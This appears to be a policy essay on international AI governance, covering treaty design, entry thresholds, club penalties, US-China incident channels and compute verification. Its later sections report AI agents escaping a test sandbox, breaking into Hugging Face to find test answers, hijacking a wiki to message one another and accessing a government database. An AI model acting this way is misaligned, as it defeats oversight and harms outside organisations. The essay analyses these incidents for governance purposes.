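Non-members changed some of their conduct, though it is hard to say how much of this was due to the treaties. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991 and has not made any since 1997, but it stopped using and exporting them before the mine ban treaty existed. China also stopped exporting them. Open trade in antipersonnel mines nearly disappeared, and the number of countries making them fell from more than 50 to around a dozen. The treaty's members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines.

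Companies felt some of the pressure too. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making them. It said the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales.

The war in Ukraine showed the limits of this restraint. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both weapons heavily. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. States outside the treaties seem to have held back mainly while they had little military need for these weapons.

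### The withdrawals since 2025

Five members of the landmine treaty later left it, saying that they too needed mines to defend themselves. All five border Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025.

A state can leave the landmine treaty with only six months' notice, but a state at war cannot leave until the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

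Only five of the treaty's roughly 165 members left, but they were among the members most likely to need mines, so their promises had mattered more than those of countries with no dangerous neighbour. Norway also borders Russia and stayed, so the threat does not fully explain the decision to leave. Even so, a treaty among the willing is much less secure when a member may have to fight a non-member that uses the banned weapon.

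A ban on autonomous weapons would put its members under more pressure than the landmine ban did. An army without landmines can delay an attacker in other ways, but it may have no good substitute for drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link. A treaty would have a better chance of lasting if it banned only some uses, such as attacks on people carried out without meaningful human control, and regulated the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed rules along these lines.

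Compliance is also harder to verify. Investigators can dig up a mine and often tell who made it, but a drone that attacks under a soldier's control one day might choose its own target the next, after only a software update.

### Where the weapons talks could go next

After talks in Geneva failed to produce a negotiating mandate, public calls to move the issue to another forum came mainly from campaigners. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the group's chair, Max Tegmark, urges frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold also concludes that states will have to pursue rules elsewhere. Neither names a government that has offered to host negotiations, and none appears to have made such an offer publicly by early December 2026.

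The pro-treaty governments had put their effort into the CCW. According to the Future of Life Institute, ministers at a September forum in New York, co-sponsored by six governments, called for negotiations to begin at the November conference. Løvold reports that Pakistan warned the conference that the decision made there would make or break the convention's credibility. Pakistan was complaining about the CCW but not planning to leave it.

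The obvious alternatives are a separate conference, like the one that produced the landmine treaty, or a General Assembly resolution that starts negotiations. Campaigners count 98 states as open to a binding instrument, which is just over half of the UN's members and probably enough to win a vote. But the new Geneva mandate runs through 2028, so hesitant governments have a respectable reason to wait.

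States could also work both inside and outside the CCW. In 2011, the United States and other military powers proposed a CCW protocol on cluster munitions. About 50 states rejected it, mostly because they already had a stronger treaty, which the majority had written outside the CCW. The consensus rule that had helped stop negotiations in 2006 now let these states block the weaker protocol and protect their treaty.

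### How many ratifications to require

The nuclear test-ban treaty shows that winning a vote on a text may not be enough. India blocked the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, where it passed by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations or related work. India is one of them, so it can still prevent the treaty from taking effect.

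Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, although about 178 states have ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

A treaty that every state on a list must ratify is hard to bring into force, even if nearly all of them are willing. If each of 44 listed states had an independent 98% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 41%. The landmine treaty instead needed ratification by any 40 states. If 100 states were interested and each had an independent 50% chance of ratifying, the chance of at least 40 ratifications would be about 98%.

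A low threshold suits a treaty that helps its members even if others stay out, such as a promise to share incident reports. It is a poor choice for a weakest-link good, because the first members would take on the obligations without getting the protection. The test-ban negotiators had a reason for their list, since a ban that left out some countries with nuclear programmes might have put the others at a disadvantage.

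A high threshold also does not reliably stop free-riding. In the ten-state example, a clause requiring all ten states to join would leave a hold-out with 0 instead of the 22 it could get by joining. But the hold-out might reasonably expect the other nine to write a new treaty without it, since they could each gain 19 by doing so.

An AI treaty could set its threshold for entry into force by computing power instead of by the number of states. On the UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers, a threshold above 25% of capacity would require the United States to join, and one above 85% would also require China. Negotiators would have to decide openly whose absence they could tolerate, and update the figures as countries built more supercomputers.

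The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set very demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them for itself. It took effect among the first group of states in 1969, while Argentina, Brazil and Chile became full participants only in 1994. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let cautious governments wait for the leading AI states without holding back those that wanted to start.

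The test-ban treaty has also been of some use despite the missing ratifications. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country to carry out a confirmed nuclear test explosion. An AI agreement that was not yet in force could likewise support shared testing or monitoring if someone paid for it.

### Making it costly to stay outside

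The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals combined an entry threshold with trade penalties. To take effect, it needed ratification by 11 states that together used at least two thirds of the chemicals. From 1990 members could not import the chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to most non-members. A country that stayed out could therefore lose both customers and supplies. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009, and the world has stopped making nearly all the chemicals the protocol originally covered.

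The Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked partly because joining was already attractive. Companies such as DuPont were developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and the reduction in skin cancer alone made the protocol worthwhile for the United States. If compliance had been ruinously expensive, penalties would have had to provide much more of the incentive to join.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tested penalties in a harder case by modelling 15 regions that could join a club with a minimum carbon price. Members charged a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, not just on goods that cause high emissions. He ran the model with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from 0% to 10%.

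Without a tariff, no coalition that made large emission cuts was stable. With tariffs of a few per cent, most or all regions joined when the carbon price was moderate. A carbon price of $100 was much harder to sustain because a region could save more by leaving than it would lose to the tariff.

Each region in the model compares the cost of membership with the penalty for staying out. Suppose an AI safety agreement would cost a country $2 billion a year and it sells goods worth $30 billion a year to the members. A 5% tariff would cost it $1.5 billion, so it would stay out unless membership had other benefits. A 10% tariff would cost it $3 billion, so it would join. If it sold only $10 billion to the members, the tariff would have to exceed 20%. This calculation ignores lost sales, but it shows why a club of small markets can put little pressure on a large economy to join.

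Nordhaus also assumed that governments would change trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders would not retaliate, but neither assumption is safe. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. A group that penalised the United States for ignoring AI safety rules could face similar threats.

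### What an AI club could withhold

Members of an AI club could withhold advanced chips, cloud computing, or access to their markets or best models. Chips are the closest equivalent to the chemicals in the Montreal Protocol, because a few countries control their production. Withholding chips also has an advantage over carbon tariffs, since a state without enough chips is less able to build a dangerous system.

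The United States and its partners in Pax Silica could impose such a penalty, but existing American controls work differently. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

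A penalty encourages a government to join only if joining would end the penalty. China has no such assurance, because the United States would still have a competitive reason to withhold the chips even if China accepted every safety rule that Washington proposed. To turn its controls into a club penalty, Washington would have to say which conditions China could meet and what it would then be allowed to buy.

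The threat also weakens as its target finds other suppliers. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has leverage, but each new restriction gives China more reason to reduce that leverage.

Countries without chip factories can restrict access to their markets, as the EU does with its AI Act. This is useful for products but does little about a system that a company or an army uses only in its own country. Withholding models is even less effective, because anyone can already download very capable ones.

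A club that wanted poorer countries to join would probably do better with rewards. It could offer computing time, trained staff or money for local testing, much as the Montreal fund paid for new equipment.

### Starting with Washington and Beijing

None of these methods gives other countries much leverage over the United States or China, so it may make sense to begin with what those two will accept. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom took this approach to nuclear testing. In July 1963, after years of stalled talks, they took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. More than 100 other countries signed the treaty, but France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

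The lesson for AI is to start with measures that each side can check for itself or would want to take anyway. Sharing warnings about dangerous incidents fits these criteria better than limiting training.

American and Chinese economic officials discussed early warnings and information about AI risks in New York in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls the New York talks the two countries' first AI dialogue. Unlike the Geneva meeting, the New York talks led to a standing arrangement.

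President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that it had not produced a formal AI agreement. Within hours, the two governments published parallel statements, not a treaty signed by both leaders. Both statements commit to holding a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and opening a channel for reporting AI incidents.

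*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions. The Americans wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese wrote "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026". The two sides have also not defined what counts as an incident, which matters more than these small differences.

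Bessent said the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But as of 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have required an American warning to China.

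A channel is also useless if one side will not answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular tests of the AI channel, with named officials on duty, would reduce that risk. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

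### What appears in writing from both sides

Expectations rose before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue there would include sharing testing methods. After the meeting, officials made larger claims than they had in September, but with less in writing.

| Point | American source | Chinese source |
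|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written statement, September | Written statement, September |
| Incident channel | Written statement, September | Written statement, September |
| AI under human control | – | Xi's position, in the official account of 19 November |
| "Guardrails" for AI | News reports of Trump's account of the meeting | – |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview, 20 November | – |

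The claim about guardrails is the vaguest. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to establish them but identifies no specific rule. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could want a deal with China and oppose global regulation without contradicting himself, but other governments would then have little say in the deal.

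Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, but presents this as his proposal rather than an agreed point. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

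The leaders may well have agreed in private to what Bessent described, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden on human control of nuclear weapons, which both governments included in their written accounts. The agreement Bessent described also covers far more decisions. His wording varied from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and the second phrase could exclude most uses of an autonomous drone.

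It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place as a separate meeting. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks, as AsiaOne reports them, mentions one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip restrictions as one of several tests of the relationship.

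The September commitments are still worth having. They require little of either country, and a warning could help both even if they trusted each other on nothing else. However, the commitments do not limit what either country builds, and it is unclear from China's published list whether other states could join the channel or receive its warnings.

### Choosing an approach

Governments can combine these approaches, as they did in the Montreal Protocol, but they first have to know what kind of obstruction they face. A new forum won't bring in a state whose technology they need, and they don't need a tariff if they only want to get around a veto.

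| Approach | Obstruction it answers | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty outside the blocked forum | One state vetoes a text that most others want | Non-members' weapons threaten members enough to make them leave |
| Low entry threshold | Some states are slow to ratify or never do | The treaty's benefit depends on a state that stays out |
| High threshold or list of required states | States fear being bound before their rivals are | One required state refuses to ratify |
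| Rewards for members or penalties for outsiders | States free-ride or cannot afford to comply | Outsiders can do without what members offer or withhold, or can retaliate |
| Agreement between the leading AI states first | The states that matter most reject wider rules | Either state stops cooperating, or developers elsewhere catch up |

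## What participation and obstruction change for AI safety

Governments can reach an agreement without an unwilling state, but it makes people safer only if it changes what developers and armies do. Obstruction does harm only if things would have gone better without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Russia had accepted treaty talks in Geneva, so any judgement about the harm involves some guesswork.

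A state's refusal could make AI less safe in five ways.

| Path | How a refusal could do harm | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Developers or armies stay free to do something dangerous | Their conduct with and without the rule |
| Time | Talks that succeed in the end take longer | What developers built during the delay |
| Shared knowledge | Other countries lack expertise or test results | Reports and tests before and after the refusal |
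| Pressure on companies | Companies drop promises that no government enforces | Promises kept with and without government support |
| Warning of incidents | Others hear too late to protect themselves | When they heard and when they could have heard |

### The record of other treaties

The broadest evidence on rules comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). It found 224 studies that measured what treaties had achieved and combined the results of the 82 strongest. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Of the design features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to improve results in those weaker fields.

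A 2016 plan for a related review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed policy area, enforcement and study design among the factors to compare, so the researchers are unlikely to have found the pattern by chance and then emphasized it.

Researchers can estimate what would have happened without a treaty by projecting earlier trends. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* did this for cigarette consumption after the tobacco treaty was adopted in 2003. Consumption was already falling, and it did not fall significantly faster after adoption. But the treaty may have helped in ways that global consumption figures don't show. Uruguay relied on it when defending its tobacco rules before a tribunal, and *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls it "of paramount importance" to that defence.

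The 2022 review is an imperfect guide to AI treaties. Governments choose which treaties to join, so members may be states that would have behaved well anyway, which would make a treaty look more effective than it is. Treaties may also deal with the most stubborn problems, which would make them look less effective than they are. And if a treaty changes outsiders' conduct too, as the landmine ban may have done with exports, comparing members with non-members will miss part of its effect. The review's finding on enforcement is also only a correlation across treaties. States may accept penalties mostly where they already want the result, as they often do in trade, so adding penalties to an AI treaty might drive states away.

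Voluntary texts have a weak record as well. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined how a code on recruiting health workers from abroad worked in four rich countries. Four years after the code's adoption, most of the officials and experts interviewed saw no significant policy change as a direct result. The study draws on work by Hoffman and Røttingen, who argued that such agreements need to fit the participants' interests and have both some means of promoting compliance and strong groups pushing for action. AI summit declarations have no penalties and ask governments to restrain companies whose foreign rivals might not hold back.

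A state that blocks an ordinary, unenforced AI declaration probably does little direct harm. Blocking an agreement with inspections and penalties could do much more harm, but governments have not yet come close to reaching one.

### Blocked rules and lost time

Even if Russia had accepted the word "negotiate" in November 2026, the parties would have spent up to two years drafting, so no army would have faced a new restriction that year. Any harm from Russia's refusal will come after 2028, and the case for expecting it is based on forecasts.

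The Council of Europe treaty is a better example of a rule that a state weakened, because American negotiators helped make its full application to private companies optional. The EU regulates companies through its own law. The loss is therefore greatest in countries that would have regulated companies only because a treaty required it, though nobody knows yet whether any such countries exist.

Delay could do more harm in AI than in most other fields. At the rate cited in the UN panel's first report, leading systems would become able to complete software tasks 11 to 64 times longer during a two-year delay, and rules designed for the earlier systems might no longer be suitable.

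But time is only lost if governments would have used it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, says he thinks slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense. The question then was "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day could not act coherently as agents, so researchers could have learned little from them about how agents go wrong. This is a good argument against an early pause, but governments could still have prepared in other ways. For example, they could have written incident-reporting rules in 2023 and had them ready by 2026.

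### Less is missing from the science than one might expect

The evidence on shared knowledge is better, because researchers can compare the same work before and after a state's refusal. The visible loss was small both when the United States stopped backing the International AI Safety Report, which kept its chapters on severe risks, and when nine other institutes tested AI agents together without the American one.

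The network's first two joint exercises used only models that anyone could download, while some of the most worrying behaviour has appeared in models that companies use only internally. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR depends on the companies for access. A willing American government might have obtained similar evidence for its foreign partners, but it might also have kept that evidence secret, so nobody can say how much those partners lost.

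### What became of the Seoul promises

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to state, before the Paris summit, the point at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies joined later.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, all of them among the 20 that signed. Publishing a policy is the easier part of what the signatories agreed to do. Those not on the list include IBM and the French company Mistral.

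The harder promise, to stop at a red line, has fared worse. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and its index does not check compliance with each clause of the Seoul text. But the companies signed a very similar promise in Seoul, so the finding still suggests that commitment is weakening.

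This is hard to blame on any state. The American and French governments both endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul, yet IBM and Mistral were not on METR's list. Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed the company commitments even though China did not endorse the statement. The United States turned against the summits' safety agenda in 2025, which may have made it easier for companies to retreat, but competition between the companies could explain the retreat on its own.

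Companies do sometimes hold back. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). The pause came after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, so that attack probably influenced the decision more than anything governments had declared in Seoul.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

That attack happened during a test in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it discovered suspicious activity on 19 July. It connected this activity to the intrusion and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July.

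Private organisations did most of the publicly known investigating. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR (2026). They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) mentions that OpenAI also decided which days counted as the incident. That period left out the warning signs of May and June.

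Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The National (2026), but the newspaper could not establish whether OpenAI had told the FBI or the White House. An OpenAI spokesperson later said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Alabama opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). A European Commission official quoted in an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them.

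No multilateral body is known to have helped detect, stop or investigate the attack. The OECD logged it in a public database, with an AI-written summary and a note that the entry does not represent the organisation's official views. The UN's scientific panel published its brief two months later, and the Security Council discussed the risks two days after that.

In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the overlooked security precautions as the immediate lesson, but it is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure can spread across borders.

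### Whether an earlier warning was possible

California already requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

Suppose the law had covered agents that break out of their test environment. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test on 27 June, and on 5 July they found that someone or something had taken over an internal software server.

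| Deadline for reporting | Report on the events of 27 June due | Report on the events of 5 July due |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 12 July, during the attack | 20 July, after the attack |
| 3 days | 30 June | 8 July, three days before the attack reached Hugging Face |

A three-day reporting deadline could have produced a warning in time, but California's 15-day deadline would have been too slow. Even a prompt report might not have helped, because the staff on duty on 27 June had decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI admits the leaders responsible did not yet understand the significance of the agents' message board.

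Both companies are American, so a better domestic rule would have been enough. Any state's refusal to cooperate internationally therefore made almost no difference in this case.

On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed another case, which did cross a border. An OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. In an incident like that, a foreign government needs to hear from the developer or the developer's government, but the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on that week was not designed to warn Australia.

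### National law as a substitute

National and regional laws now do much of what people once expected of international rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to general-purpose models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. In California, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Even the Trump administration took on what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper" after Anthropic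 revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April.

EU law has already led an American company to report an AI incident, without a treaty requiring it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI filed the report with the European Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The AI Act requires such reports "without undue delay", but the incident happened in the spring and the Commission would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI has this duty despite American opposition to global governance because it wants to do business in Europe.

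This is a partial substitute. The Commission's unit for enforcing these rules had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes a duty to inform the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, so a government in Africa or Asia may never hear of an incident. The Act does not cover armies. In the United States, policymakers depended on voluntary disclosure for what they learned about the July break-in, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

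Some researchers would still start with national law. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the UN panel for treating the break-in mainly as a failure of the model, when ordinary corporate liability could deal with a company that did not secure its tests. They are right that liability needs no agreement among 193 states. But it works best when the victim can identify and sue the company, which is harder when the developer is in an unfriendly country.

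### The case for blocking and the case against

People who defend a state's right to block global rules have serious arguments. Governments may regulate before anyone understands the technology, and a treaty is hard to correct afterwards. A world body could give officials, including those of authoritarian states, control over a technology that affects almost everything. Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the technology sooner. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, also expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

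The opposing view is that safety measures do little if the countries that build the most powerful models ignore them, and that each country that stays out gives the others a reason to rush. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have, according to UN News (2026). Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a "deadly race" in which no participant is willing to stop alone.

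Both sides tend to exaggerate what governments have blocked, because a text too weak to make AI safer is usually also too weak to hold back innovation. The American vote against the UN panel, for instance, protected no company, because a yes vote would not have restrained any. The two sides really disagree only over stronger measures, such as a binding limit on how fast developers may increase their models' abilities. A refusal by the United States or China to accept such a limit could do great harm or prevent it, depending on whether the limit was sensible.

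The evidence that states' absence intensifies the AI race is mostly indirect. It comes from models like those of Armstrong and colleagues and from statements by people inside the companies, who experience the pressure first-hand but may also find it a convenient excuse. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what makes coordination so difficult when some of the people racing hardest also say that AI is a huge and imminent danger. The question is fair, but even if company leaders agreed with one another, they could not make commitments for a foreign government.

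### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures soon afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said this ability was needed because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

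In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

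A simple example shows why these plans depend on other countries. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals, and both sides need six months to build each new generation of models. If the Americans add two months of safety work to every generation and the Chinese add none, the lead shrinks by two months each time and is gone after three generations. By then the Americans have gained six months of safety work, less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for.

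There could be more time if China also slowed down, or if the United States increased its lead by withholding chips. Amodei wants to try both, and Anthropic has urged tighter controls on Chinese companies' access to advanced computing. The two methods partly conflict, because a government has less reason to join a slowdown if it sees its rival using the slowdown to stay ahead.

Critics object to the plans for different reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the plan would benefit China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how China would respond to an overwhelming American lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its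 head proposed slowing it, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

Karpf's doubt is a good reason to put governments in charge of any limits, but the example's arithmetic still holds. If one country slows down, its government will want to know that the others are doing the same.

### What verification would have to show

amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives three examples of claims that a country might need to prove:

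- Certain computers are only running finished models, not training new ones.
- The model running on them is a particular one that has passed agreed tests.
- Training follows the code and data that the parties agreed on.

Engineers could check such claims by recording a sample of the traffic between chips and repeating part of the calculation elsewhere, or by monitoring the machines' power use. These methods aim to confirm a narrow claim without revealing model weights or customers' data. Amodo builds this kind of equipment, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic, and its own system is still a pilot.

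Verifying what a data centre is training would not be enough to control the pace of automated research. AI agents that design new models are already trained, so an operator could truthfully report that its data centre was training nothing while the agents running there made the next generation possible. Inspectors would also need to know which models were running and what they were doing. Checks on declared computers would not cover hidden ones, so governments would still need intelligence, whistleblowers or records of chip sales.

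The speed of detection also matters. Suppose a country has a 30% chance each month of detecting a rival's secret training run. A six-month run would escape detection about 12% of the time, and a two-month run about 49%. If AI makes research faster, a method that works today could become too slow. Governments would want to know such failure rates before relying on any of these tools. The start-up Lucid Computing is trying to measure how reliable these tools are, with a government-funded team that attacks the equipment and publishes the results even when the equipment fails.
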